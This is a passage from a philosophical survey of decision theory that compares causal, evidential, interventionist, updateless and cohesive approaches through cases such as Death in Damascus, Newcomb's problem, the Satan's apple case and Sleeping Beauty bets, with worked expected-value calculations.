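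Causal theorists have an answer in Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, which Fusco partly defends in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. The agent works out what each act is worth, becomes slightly more confident that she will perform the acts worth more than her current average, and repeats this until her confidence stops changing. In Gallow's version of the case, she ends up 80% confident that she will go to Aleppo. At that point the two cities are worth the same, so she may go to either. But 40% of agents who end up in Aleppo live, compared with 10% of those who end up in Damascus, and that difference matters to her.

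CDT has the opposite problem if a fairy godmother replaces Death and leaves a cake in the city where she predicted the agent would go. With the same percentages, Aleppo is worth 1 + 5a and Damascus 9 − 5a. Under CDT, an agent who starts out more than 80% confident of going to Aleppo should therefore go there, although the chance of cake is 60% for people who go to Aleppo and 90% for people who go to Damascus. Gallow points out that she could form the intention to go to Damascus. That would make her more confident of going, and going would then be rational under CDT. So CDT permits her to change her mind and then to act on the change, but it doesn't permit a plan to do both.

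Fusco would relax Skyrms's account to avoid this result. In one example, a predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the agent to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected him to take a free bus there. An agent who is 75% confident of staying values staying at $7.50 and the bus at $3.75, so on Skyrms's account he stays and collects $10. Fusco would permit him to board the bus, because he will value going more than staying once he is more than 40% confident of going, and he will find $15 in Secaucus.

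### Whether a deliberating agent can predict herself

All these figures depend on a, and Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that an agent should have any such number while she is deciding. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues from betting. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee and is offered a bet that pays $10 if she chooses tea. She controls what she drinks, so she can guarantee that she wins, and she should pay anything up to $10 for the bet. If her willingness to bet measures her probability, she is already certain that she will have tea. But then she no longer regards coffee as a real possibility, and she has no choice left for a theory to guide. Levi accepts that she could have probabilities for her acts without using them to bet or to value her options, but he calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

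Rabinowicz rejects the argument in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, because a woman may be willing to take the bet and have tea without being willing to take the bet alone. If she has any doubt about whether she will have tea, she should be wary of paying close to $10 for a chance of $10. Levi answers that while she is deliberating, "take the bet and have tea" is a single option she is sure she can carry out, and if she doubts it, she is predicting her behaviour rather than choosing it.

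The ban also has odd consequences, and Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* describes several. A person who thinks at noon that she is 50% likely to order red wine would have to lose that probability when she started to deliberate and get it back when she finished, though she had learned nothing in between. Events linked to a person's acts would lose their probabilities too. If a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he could not assign a probability to her worrying.

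Levi and Spohn's view that an agent must not assign probabilities to her own acts does not help CDT in Death in Damascus. The agent's probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.1 + 0.5a, where a is her probability of going there herself, so anyone who knows the first probability can work out the second. If she must not have a probability for her own journey, she must not have one for Death's location either. She can say only that the probability of Death being in Aleppo is between 10% and 60%, which makes Aleppo worth between 4 and 9 and Damascus between 1 and 6. Without a definite P(K), CDT cannot choose between the cities, although it can still recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem without one.

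*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a milder thesis, that nobody can always predict a free agent, even with full information about her. If that is right, it may limit how accurate Death could be, but it doesn't stop the agent from having a probability for her own journey.

James Joyce, a causal theorist, takes a position between Levi's and the ordinary view that the probabilities of one's own acts should follow the evidence. In a passage that Gallow quotes, Joyce says that a deliberating agent may ignore her evidence about what she will do and adjust the probabilities of her acts at will. Liu and Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that such disagreements are often about words, and that Joyce's principle amounts to Levi's in different terms. They may be right about Joyce, but for someone who needs a value for each city, it matters whether she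 has a probability that she may change at will or no probability at all.

### News about the world and news about the act

Gallow avoids the dispute by revising CDT so that its advice doesn't depend on a. He says an act can bring two kinds of news. One is about how good the world already is, and he agrees with Lewis that the agent should ignore it. The other is about how much good the act itself will do, and he says she should heed it.

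For a choice between two acts, A and B, he measures the second kind of news by asking how much better A would do than B, according to the beliefs she would have if she learned that she was doing A:

I_A(A, B) = Σ_K P(K | A) × [u(K, A) − u(K, B)]

Here u(K, A) is what A would achieve on average if the upstream facts were K. She does the same for B, using P(K | B), and compares the results:

N(A, B) = I_A(A, B) − I_B(B, A)

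If N(A, B) is positive, she should prefer A, and if it is negative, she should prefer B.

In Newcomb's problem the bracket is the same in both states, so the probabilities make no difference. The figure is $1,000 for two-boxing and −$1,000 for one-boxing, so N favours two-boxing by $2,000. The million dollars drops out because it is part of what the world has already provided.

In Death in Damascus the probabilities do matter, because which city is better depends on where Death is:

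Aleppo: 0.6 × (0 − 10) + 0.4 × (10 − 0) = −2

Damascus: 0.9 × (0 − 10) + 0.1 × (10 − 0) = −8

Whichever city she chooses, she will expect that the other would have been better, but by less if she goes to Aleppo. N favours Aleppo by 6, however confident she was at the start that she would go there. With the cake, the figures are +2 for Aleppo and +8 for Damascus, so she should go to Damascus. EDT agrees with Gallow's theory in both cases but disagrees with it about Newcomb's problem.

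Lewis blamed the term P(K | A) for EDT's errors, but in Gallow's formula that term can't by itself make an act attractive. If paying for a sign costs a dollar and changes nothing else, the bracket is −$1 in every state, so the total is negative whatever the probabilities. A follower of Gallow's theory in John's position in Torture would keep his money. For two acts, the formula is also closer to CDT than it looks, because N(A, B) is exactly twice A's advantage under CDT for an agent who thinks she is equally likely to do either. In Death in Damascus, when a is 50%, Aleppo's advantage is 3 under CDT and 6 under N.

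With three or more acts, comparing them in pairs can produce a circle of preferences. Gallow gives an example with three boxes, P, Q and R, in which a predictor with 80% accuracy leaves $50 in R if she predicts P, $150 in P if she predicts Q, and $100 in Q if she predicts R. The formula favours P over Q by 115, Q over R by 80, and R over P by 15. Gallow's remedy, adapted from a voting method, is to list the preferences from strongest to weakest and strike out any that would complete a circle with those above it. This removes the preference for R over P, so the agent takes P. If two preferences are equally strong, the agent can list them in either order, and she may choose any act that ranks first in at least one of the resulting rankings.

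Gallow acknowledges two drawbacks. One is that his theory can reject the only act that is ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense. In a case from Skyrms, an agent chooses one of three shells, the first of which always covers $1. If an infallible predictor expected her to take the first, the other two are empty. If he expected her to take one of the others, he put $9 under it and $10 under the remaining shell. Only the $1 shell is ratifiable, but Gallow would have her take one of the other two and collect $9, which few people will mind.

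The second problem is more serious for a causal theorist. In the Semi-Frustrator, a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, an agent points to a white box or a black one and gets what is in it. A predictor has put $100 in the box she expected the agent not to point to. Her predictions are always correct for people who point with the left hand, but only half the time for people who point with the right. Using the right hand costs a small fee, say $1. Wherever the money is, pointing to a box with the right hand gets $1 less than pointing to the same box with the left. Yet Gallow's theory recommends the right hand. It favours pointing to either box with the right hand over pointing to the other box with the left by 98, but favours the left hand over the right for the same box by only 2, and the stronger preferences override the weaker ones.

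Gallow accepts this result and finds it intuitive. He argues that an agent who uses her left hand will also be certain that another act would have done better, so this certainty is no special reason against using her right. That is a fair reply to the charge of irrationality. But she spends the dollar on an act that does nothing to put money in the box she points to and is only evidence that the money is there. Apart from the presence of the other box, this looks very much like managing the news in the narrow sense. If she could point only to the black box, then on his theory she should use her left hand and save the dollar.

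The theory also fails to protect the buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, as a calculation from its definitions shows. If he buys a box, he expects to lose $0.25. If he refuses, and we again assume that the seller always predicts a purchase, he expects that buying either box would have gained him $0.50. Refusing therefore looks like the larger mistake, and Gallow's formula favours buying by $0.25.

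### Controlling a belief without controlling the fact

In the later paper *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow explains why news about the world is so tempting. An agent chooses between two boxes that contain the same amount of money. A predictor whom she trusts completely put $100 in each if he foresaw that she would take the left box, and $10 in each if he foresaw that she would take the right. Under EDT, the left box is worth $100 and the right $10, so a follower of EDT would pay up to $90 to take the left box rather than the right. Under CDT, neither box is better, since both contain the same amount.

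As she wavers, her confidence that there is $100 in the boxes should rise and fall with her inclination to take the left one. She therefore controls what it is rational for her to believe about the money, and Gallow thinks people mistake this for control over the money itself. As a test, he suggests imagining a friend who can see into both boxes. Whatever the friend sees, he will not care which box she takes, and if she pays $90 for the left one, he will see her waste the money.

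An evidentialist can rightly object that the friend knows something she doesn't, and that she has to act on her own evidence. But she can be sure what he would think without knowing what he sees, because he would think the same in either case. The test is less useful in Death in Damascus, where a friend who could see whether Death was in Damascus or Aleppo would send her to the other city, so his advice would depend on what he saw. A causal theorist can therefore accept Gallow's lesson about the boxes and still need a theory, such as Gallow's earlier one, for cases where the better act depends on the state of the world.

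Gallow (2021), in a draft of *Decision and Foreknowledge*, extends the lesson to knowledge of the future. There are two presents, one for the agent and one for her sister. One contains a toy and the other coal. An oracle who can see the future tells the agent that the present she will put a sticker on contains the toy. The toy is worth 100 to her, and before hearing from the oracle she thought every combination of present and sticker equally likely. Under Christopher Hitchcock's version of CDT, the agent's act is set by intervention and only then is the oracle's news taken into account, so she values putting the sticker on her own present at 100 and on her sister's at 0. Gallow objects that the sticker doesn't move the toy. Under ordinary CDT, the agent takes the news into account first and values both placements at 50. Hitchcock's rule has the same fault as setting a policy before updating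 on the blackmailer's letter, and Gallow calls the result managing the news from the future.

### Conditioning on interventions

Other causal theorists keep EDT's formula but change what goes into it. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed in 1994 that an agent should condition on an intervention to act, and not on the act itself. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, writes the rule as follows, where y is a state of the world and V is the value of the outcome:

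Σ_y P(y | decide(x)) × V(decide(x), y)

An intervention here is a cause from outside the causal model that settles how the agent acts. Under the causal Markov condition, an axiom of causal modelling, two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or someone has conditioned on a common effect. In Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction share a cause, the agent's earlier state of mind. The intervention does not share that cause, so it gives her no evidence about the prediction. P(full | decide(one-box)) therefore equals P(full | decide(two-box)), and the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher. On this view, followers of EDT and CDT can agree on the rule and disagree only about what a genuine choice is.

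The agent in Newcomb's problem has strong reason to think that she is not intervening, since the predictor is nearly always right about people like her. Stern defends the interventionists by arguing that rational standards apply only to genuine choices, so the agent should set aside the likely case in which her choice is not genuine and choose for the unlikely one in which it is. This gives the causalist's answer, but the advice fits a situation that she probably isn't in. Schwarz objects that an intervention, in the technical sense, could be a random electromagnetic fluctuation that makes the agent take one box. She doesn't control such a fluctuation, so conditioning on it is a poor way to evaluate anything she might do.

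Conditioning on interventions does not always prevent news management either. Stern illustrates this in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* with a case by Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random tonight and break down its door. An infallible crystal ball shows a householder that her door will be down tomorrow morning. She could kick it down herself, but she would hurt her foot. If she intervenes to kick it, the probability that he burgles her house is only 1 in 1,000, because the kick explains what she saw. If she doesn't, the probability is much higher. The interventionist's rule therefore recommends kicking, provided she minds burglary enough, although the kick doesn't affect the burglar's choice and is only evidence that he has chosen another house. The rule recommends this without conditioning on her act in the way that EDT does.

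The trouble arises because the broken door is a common effect of her kick and the burglar, and she already knows about it. Stern's remedy is to have her update on a second intervention, one that brings the door down regardless of her and the burglar. The probability of burglary is then 1 in 1,000 whether or not she kicks, so she spares her foot. She didn't see this intervention in the crystal ball, but Stern replies that she need not believe it happened. She need only set aside the other possibilities while she deliberates, because a genuine choice must be independent of everything she already has evidence about. Stern finds this idea in Frank Ramsey's 1929 remark that our present volitions are, for us, irrelevant to the past, and connects it with Levi and Spohn. The remedy departs from ordinary conditioning, and Stern acknowledges that this could start a new argument against CDT.

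An agent's own probabilities can also differ from the objective chances. The causal Markov condition is plausible for chances, but someone who doesn't know whether a coin is biased will take heads on the first toss as a sign of heads on the second, though neither toss affects the other. Similarly, an agent may take her own choice as a sign of something it cannot cause. Stern proposes to solve this problem by requiring that, just before a genuine choice, no option has a higher chance of being chosen than any other. EDT would then give the same recommendations as CDT, but Stern leaves open whether real choices meet this requirement.

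### Judging an act by what one will believe afterwards

Andy Egan reached a more radical conclusion in 2007. In his case Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator, and she wants to shoot only if she will hit him. She may have a brain lesion that makes people inclined to murder and spoils their aim. She is fairly confident that she doesn't have it, and she doesn't expect to shoot.

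Suppose, with invented figures, that hitting is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. Mary thinks she is 20% likely to have the lesion, but 80% likely if she shoots. People with the lesion hit 10% of the time and people without it hit 90% of the time. By her present beliefs she has a 74% chance of hitting, so CDT values shooting at 4.8. By the beliefs she will have once she shoots, the chance is 26% and the value is −4.8. Egan thinks it clear that she should not shoot. He argues that she can foresee what she will learn by shooting, and that she should act now on those later, better-informed beliefs.

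Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, shows where the argument leads. Write A □→ S for Gibbard and Harper's counterfactual, "if I did A, S would result". Where they use its present probability as the weight on an outcome, Egan's argument uses the probability she will give it after acting, P(A □→ S | A). If she does A, the counterfactual is true exactly when S results. Therefore:

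P(A □→ S | A) = P((A □→ S) and A) ÷ P(A) = P(S and A) ÷ P(A) = P(S | A)

The last term is the weight that EDT uses. A follower of CDT who evaluates each act by what she expects to believe after performing it will always choose as EDT recommends. Mary will not shoot, but she will also take one box in Newcomb's problem, where Egan thinks CDT is right. Gibbard and Harper had already proved the central equation in their 1978 paper.

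The result needs several assumptions, including strong centring, the principle that when A is true, "if I did A, S would result" has the same truth value as S. Some philosophers reject strong centring because of chance. If someone tosses a fair coin and it lands heads, it may seem wrong to say that it would have landed heads if tossed. Lewis's version of CDT avoids such claims by using counterfactuals about chances, such as "if I tossed it, the chance of heads would be 50%". But Fusco proves that the collapse happens with these too, so a causal theorist gains little by giving up strong centring for ordinary outcomes.

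The argument from anticipation also assumes that the agent will know what she has done and will update on it by conditioning. The first assumption is hard to deny in ordinary cases, but Fusco would rather question the second, because some statements seem to change people's beliefs other than by conditioning. Someone who gave rain no chance and then accepts that it might rain should give it some chance, but conditioning can never raise a probability from zero. Fusco suggests that counterfactuals about chances work similarly. If an agent is certain that an act would make the chance of S 30%, then after performing it she should be 30% confident of S, whatever conditioning would imply. Fusco offers this only as a start, and a causal theorist who adopts it has to explain why conditioning doesn't apply to such counterfactuals when it applies to so much other learning.

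A simpler reply leaves conditioning alone. Egan's rule evaluates each act by a different set of beliefs, those that would follow that act. In Newcomb's problem, this is the familiar comparison between a confident one-boxer and a confident two-boxer, and having better-informed beliefs does not require it. A causal theorist can therefore let the agent anticipate everything she will believe and still reject the comparison that produces EDT.

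This reply leaves her without an answer in Death in Damascus, because whichever city she goes to, she will believe once there that the other would have been better. She must either compare how big a mistake each choice would be, as Gallow proposes, or accept Skyrms's verdict that she may go to either city.

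## Whether to judge a choice before or after the evidence arrives

Egan's rule evaluates an act by what the agent will believe once she has performed it. Other philosophers evaluate it by what she believed before she saw any evidence. The difference matters most when an agent would have committed herself to a policy but never had the chance, and her evidence now favours breaking it. She has to decide whether she is bound by the policy even though she never committed to it.

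In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, fills the second box for people who would leave the $1,000 whatever they saw, and leaves it empty for people who would take both boxes whatever they saw. Before looking, a follower of EDT would commit to leaving the $1,000, but once she has looked she takes both boxes, as a follower of CDT does. Followers of both theories therefore have to decide whether to judge a choice before or after the evidence arrives.

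### The Binding Principle

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne raised the question in 2004 with a case that needs no predictor. As Meacham retells it, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that she has answered every offer within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses Eden, which is worth 10 to her. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any one piece makes her slightly better off and cannot turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. If she treats her choices as independent, she should take every piece according to both EDT and CDT, and she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly all the apple and keep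 Eden.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne held that Eve lacked a useful ability, the ability to bind herself, and that the theories were not at fault. Meacham states the idea behind this as the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory.

The principle would excuse EDT for many poor choices. In a case by Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. The expected value per game is therefore $0.70 for a bet on the Yankees and −$0.70 for a bet on the Red Sox. But before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. Whichever she hears, EDT favours the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet costs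 less. A follower of EDT therefore backs the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 over the series, while a follower of CDT ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. If the follower of EDT could have bound herself before hearing any predictions, she too would have backed the Yankees.

The same excuse would apply to Torture and XOR Blackmail, which critics use to show that EDT manages the news. It applies because followers of EDT who could bind themselves beforehand would refuse to pay in both cases.

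CDT would also benefit from binding, though less. In a variant of Death in Damascus by Reed Richter, a man stands halfway between the two cities, an hour from each, with five hours until jackals come for anyone still outside. Each step towards a city makes him more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns round, and he spends four hours going back and forth in the desert. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk to it. But binding doesn't help a follower of CDT in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born. As Meacham notes, the principle therefore undermines the best replies to the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection, which then applies only to CDT.

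Meacham rejects the principle, because an agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different decision problem. He compares the principle to an excuse some causal theorists make for Death in Damascus, that the trouble disappears if the traveller can let a coin decide. The trouble does disappear if Death cannot foresee the coin, but the traveller then has a 50% chance of living, where before he had almost none. Omniscience would also help him, and nobody thinks this excuses a theory for giving bad advice to people who aren't omniscient. Meacham accepts only the weaker principle that a bad result is no fault in any particular theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. This principle does not excuse EDT or CDT, because other theories avoid these results.

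### Acting on a commitment one never made

Meacham's own example of such a theory is cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem an agent might face, where a problem consists of her current probabilities, her current utilities and her options. The value of a strategy S is:

CoEU(S) = Σ_w ic(w : S) × iu(w)

Here w is a possible world, and ic and iu are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The colon can be read evidentially, as conditioning on S, or causally, in terms of what following S would bring about. She then performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to her present problem. She needs no willpower or earlier plan, since the theory is a rule for what to do now.

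People often ask Meacham why an agent should do what seemed reasonable by her initial probabilities when she has since learned more. He answers that her learning does count, because the strategy takes her current probabilities as an input. And if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current probabilities, the objection assumes what it was supposed to show. He is less sure which initial probabilities to use. The ones she happened to start life with seem arbitrary, so he prefers "ur-priors", the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence. He also admits that the theory has odd results of its own. For example, it implies that an alcoholic should go to a bar she likes, because going and not drinking is the best strategy, even if she is fairly sure that she will drink once there.

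Updateless choice is close to this. A person who chooses updatelessly follows the policy that was best by some prior, whatever she has observed since. Yudkowsky and Soares say that followers of functional decision theory likewise do not need to bind themselves, because they can adopt the best disposition on the spot. They add that a follower of CDT would let someone bind her to one-boxing before the prediction, but would refuse to be bound not to smoke when a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, since that would not improve her prospects. A follower of functional decision theory one-boxes and smokes without being bound.

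An agent who acts on such a hypothetical commitment cannot be managing the news in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. If she sees that the second box is empty and still leaves the $1,000, she learns nothing about the box from her act, and she would have been gladder to learn that she had taken the money. She leaves it because the policy was a good one, even though she loses $1,000 by following it in the 1% of cases where the predictor gets her wrong. Many people will think that she wastes the money, but they have to object to her loyalty to a plan she never made, not to her managing the news.

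Judging a choice from an earlier standpoint can still allow news management in the choice of policy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the lesion case, smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping cancer $1,000,000. Suppose a woman who knows nothing about her own health believes that people with a policy of smoking have the lesion more often. On the evidential version of Meacham's theory, she should adopt a policy of abstaining if it lowers her estimate of the risk by more than a tenth of a percentage point, even though abstaining doesn't reduce the risk itself. On the causal version, she should smoke, but she may also have to two-box in Newcomb's problem if the standpoint comes too late to influence the prediction.

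### Paying not to know

An agent who knows that she judges by her current evidence has a reason to be careful about what she learns. In Optional Newcomb, a follower of EDT pays $1 so that the experimenters will not show her what is in the opaque box, because staying ignorant keeps her later self one-boxing. Isaacs and Levinstein explain that she would rather commit her later self to one-boxing and keep the dollar, but she has no way to commit.

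John in Torture also pays to affect what he will see, but only to avoid bad news, since he has no later self to restrain. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore regard Torture as the more damaging case for EDT, and I think they are right that the two payments differ in purpose.

The purpose of the payment does not settle whether it is worth making. The bettor in the baseball case would pay up to $1.40 a game not to hear the predictor, since hearing him turns a bet worth $0.70 into one worth −$0.70. A causal theorist would advise her to pay, given how she will otherwise bet, but would tell the agent in Optional Newcomb to keep the dollar, since ignorance will only lead her to leave $1,000 behind. Paying for restraint is worthwhile in that case only if one-boxing is worth doing, which the two sides dispute.

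Someone who acts on the best earlier policy would not pay in either case. She bets on the Yankees whatever the predictor tells her, and under the evidential version of the policy she leaves the $1,000 whether or not she has seen inside the box. One merit Yudkowsky and Soares claim for their theory is that its followers never assign information a negative value.

### Counting the calculator twice

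*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses Paul Christiano's calculator bet, an argument for judging a choice before the evidence arrives. The bet is on a mathematical statement that a person thinks is 50% likely to be true until her calculator, which is right 99% of the time, shows "true".

Suppose there are 100 copies of her, each with a calculator, and she cares about their total winnings. Each copy who sees "true" can take a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false.

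| | Statement true | Statement false |
|---|---|---|
| Copies who see "true" | 99 | 1 |
| Total if all of them bet | +$99 | −$1,000 |

We can value the bet in three ways:

Before anyone looks: 0.5 × $99 − 0.5 × $1,000 = −$450.50

After looking, counting everyone who bets: 0.99 × $99 − 0.01 × $1,000 = +$88.01

After looking, counting only her own bet: 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01

A follower of EDT who has updated uses the second sum, because her decision to bet is evidence that the others who see "true" will bet too. She accepts, and would accept any possible loss below $9,801, as if she were 99.99% sure of the statement. The first and third sums both break even at a possible loss of $99, which corresponds to being 99% sure.

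The second sum uses the calculator's reliability twice, first to raise her confidence from 50% to 99% and then to count 99 times as many bets if the statement is true. Removing either factor gives the sensible answer. Christiano removes the first. He holds that a follower of EDT should calculate expected utility from her prior probabilities, which may reflect principles such as simplicity but should not be updated. A causal theorist keeps the update and removes the second factor, because her bet does not cause anyone else's. An agent who cares only about her own money gets the same result under EDT.

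DiGiovanni sees no mistake in using both. He argues that how likely a world is and how much one's decision matters in it are separate questions, and that a good decision takes account of both answers. In this case, though, both answers come from the same ratio of 99 to 1. A person who cares only about the copies' total winnings can check the result by supposing that groups of 100 like hers repeatedly faced such bets, with half the statements true. A group would lose an average of $450.50 each time.

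### The case for judging by present evidence

DiGiovanni answers such checks by arguing that the person who has to bet is no longer in the position from which the loss is visible. He develops this answer for a pair of bets that Rachael Briggs devised in 2010 for the Sleeping Beauty problem. Scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday. If it lands heads, they wake Beauty once, on Monday, and if tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. They offer her one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. With convenient figures, the bets pay as follows.

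| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +$17 | −$14 |
| The bet on waking | −$19 | +$6 on each of two days |
| Total if she takes every bet | −$2 | −$2 |

She values Sunday's bet at $1.50. When she wakes, the self-indication assumption makes her two-thirds confident of tails. Under EDT she also counts the winnings from both days, since she will make the same choice on each. She therefore values the waking bet at two-thirds of $12 minus one-third of $19, or about $1.67, and takes it. Together, the two bets lose her $2 however the coin landed. A follower of CDT with the same beliefs counts only today's $6, values the waking bet at about −$2.33 and refuses it.

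DiGiovanni would have Beauty commit herself on Sunday, if she can, to taking only the first bet. If she cannot, she no longer has that option when she wakes, and she then thinks tails likely enough to make the second bet worth taking. He sees no reason for her to decide as though it were still Sunday, giving heads equal weight when she now thinks it probably did not happen. He cannot refute someone who holds as a basic principle that choices should be optimal by an earlier prior, but he doubts that a sure loss gives anyone else a reason to adopt that principle.

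This is more convincing for a person who wakes up in the middle of the experiment than for Beauty, who was there on Sunday. The waking bets were worth −$3.50 by her Sunday probabilities, so she would have paid up to $3.50 to keep the scientists from offering them. She made that judgement but could not enforce it. DiGiovanni can still say that she should act on what she believes now, but he can't say that she was never in the earlier position.

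A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay challenged him about commitments that nobody made. Suppose a person resolves today that, if he ever becomes convinced of updateless choice, he will follow the policy that is best by today's probabilities. Once convinced, he may reflect that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen, with the probabilities he had then, if he had heard of the idea. It is an accident that he didn't, and he could correct it by acting as if he had. DiGiovanni replied that this would correct a mistake only from the standpoint of a hypothetical earlier self, which he doesn't share. He is happy to become updateless from now on, using his current probabilities. His policy would then depend on when he adopted it, as Son-of-CDT does. The commenter's argument has no natural stopping point short of Meacham's ur-priors, which are the probabilities of someone who knows nothing about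 the world.

DiGiovanni also argues that refusing to update does not always produce the policy that was best in advance. Ten people enter a room with their eyes closed. God tosses a fair coin and puts a red jacket on one of them at random if it lands heads, or on all ten if it lands tails. Each person in a red jacket may take a bet that pays, say, $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Judged beforehand, a policy of taking the bet is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 to each person, a loss of $0.25. One person who finds herself in a red jacket cares only about her own money and does not update, because someone was going to have a red jacket either way. She still thinks heads is 50% likely, so she values the bet at $2 and accepts. If she had updated by the self-indication assumption, she would have been ten-elevenths confident of tails and refused. Whether updating helps or hurts therefore depends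 on whether she counts other people's winnings.

Meacham defends his theory partly by saying that we have reason to accept it to the extent that it gives the intuitively correct advice. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, objects to this kind of argument. In his view, a strong feeling that one should choose an option is a feeling that there are good reasons to choose it, so the justification has to come from those reasons. Most people feel that they should smoke in the lesion case, and the reason seems to be that decisions are not about managing the news. Most people also feel that they should cooperate with an exact twin who is bound to choose as they do, and the obvious reason for that looks like news management. He would examine each reason on its merits, and he allows that he might end up accepting news management. He is wary of keeping both intuitions by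 deciding that we are algorithms, as he thinks many supporters of functional decision theory do.

He suspects that the same reasoning undermines most arguments from sure losses, because they are objections to a pattern of choices across several situations and don't identify what is wrong with the preference in any one of them. A person who wants to avoid the losses can make commitments, and he does not consider this an ad hoc repair, since her present beliefs and values already give her reason to make them. This is a fair defence for people who can commit themselves, but it does not answer Meacham's objection to the Binding Principle for those who cannot. It also does not clear John in Torture, because the case against his payment rests on a reason rather than on a feeling or a pattern of choices.

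### What an earlier self can demand

DiGiovanni cites Brian Hedden's work as a precedent. In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Hedden argues that, as far as rationality is concerned, a person's relation to herself at other times is no different from her relation to other people. The first part of his view, Synchronicity, is that the attitudes a person ought to have at a time do not directly depend on her attitudes at other times. The second, Impartiality, is that her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes should play the same role as her beliefs about anyone else's.

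Hedden argues from cases in which personal identity is unclear. Suppose a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and creates an exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. But Hedden says we need to know only what evidence the Los Angeles duplicate now has to work out what she should believe when she learns something new. If so, the rules of rational belief should not refer to personal identity. He therefore rejects even the standard rule for updating, which ties a person's new probabilities to her own old ones, and replaces it with a rule about what her present evidence supports.

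The paper is about belief, but Hedden extends the view to action in his book *Reasons without Persons*. If he is right, a plan that Beauty made on Sunday has no more authority over her on Monday than a stranger's plan for her, and a plan she never made can hardly have more authority than one she did make. Abelard Podgorski objects in *A Reply to the Synchronist* that some rational norms govern processes that take time, such as reasoning. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016), Hedden grants that such norms may exist, provided they derive from more basic norms about single moments.

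Hedden's view supports the later standpoint less than it first seems to. It conflicts with any theory on which a person's actual past resolutions bind her directly. But the ur-priors in Meacham's theory are the probabilities that anyone ought to have without evidence, not attitudes she ever had, so a duplicate who came into existence a second ago could use them too. One version of the theory uses only her present utilities and her present opinion about what her initial probabilities might have been. A person could therefore accept everything Hedden says about time and identity and still choose by the policy that was best before any evidence arrived. Ruling that out requires DiGiovanni's further claim that only the options now open to her, valued by what she now believes, are relevant.

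### Changing what a causal theorist believes about herself

We may be able to keep both standpoints. In the calculator bet, a causal theorist who updates and then counts only her own bet reaches the same answer as someone who judges in advance. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general result of this kind in 1997. Suppose everything correlated with an agent's choice is an exact copy of her, and she uses the self-indication assumption to divide her confidence among the copies. Then the best policy in advance always passes CDT's test, which means that someone who expects to follow it has no causal reason to depart from it.

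Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether this can be extended to predictors and other imperfect likenesses. They start with a predictor in Newcomb's problem who is right 75% of the time, and suppose that it tosses a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. The agent might then be the real chooser after heads, the real chooser after tails, or the simulation, and the self-indication assumption gives each a probability of one-third. If she is the simulation, one-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the box for the real chooser, and we may suppose she cares about the real chooser's winnings. If she is the real chooser, one-boxing costs her $1,000. Under CDT, one-boxing is therefore better by a third of $1,000,000 minus two-thirds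 of $1,000, or about $332,667. Judged in advance, it is better by $499,000, which is exactly one and a half times as much because, counting the simulation, one and a half choosers exist on average.

Most predictors do not run simulations, but Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might still identify with the prediction if what makes something count as her is how it behaves. In their most general version, she gives more weight to being a given part of the world the more its behaviour varies with hers. They prove that if the function linking her policy to that part's behaviour is differentiable, the policy that is best in advance always passes CDT's test.

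Policies that CDT does not recommend can also pass the test. In one example from the paper, Dorothea and her twin Theodora must each choose to cooperate or defect. Dorothea gains 2 by defecting, and she gains 3 if Theodora cooperates on both of two occasions. Theodora, who forgets the first occasion before the second, tends to behave like Dorothea but is less decisive. The table lists the policies that pass, with values calculated from the paper's definitions.

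| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Theodora's chance on each occasion | Value to Dorothea in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 2.08 |
| 36% | 36% | 1.68 |
| 88% | 81% | 2.19 |

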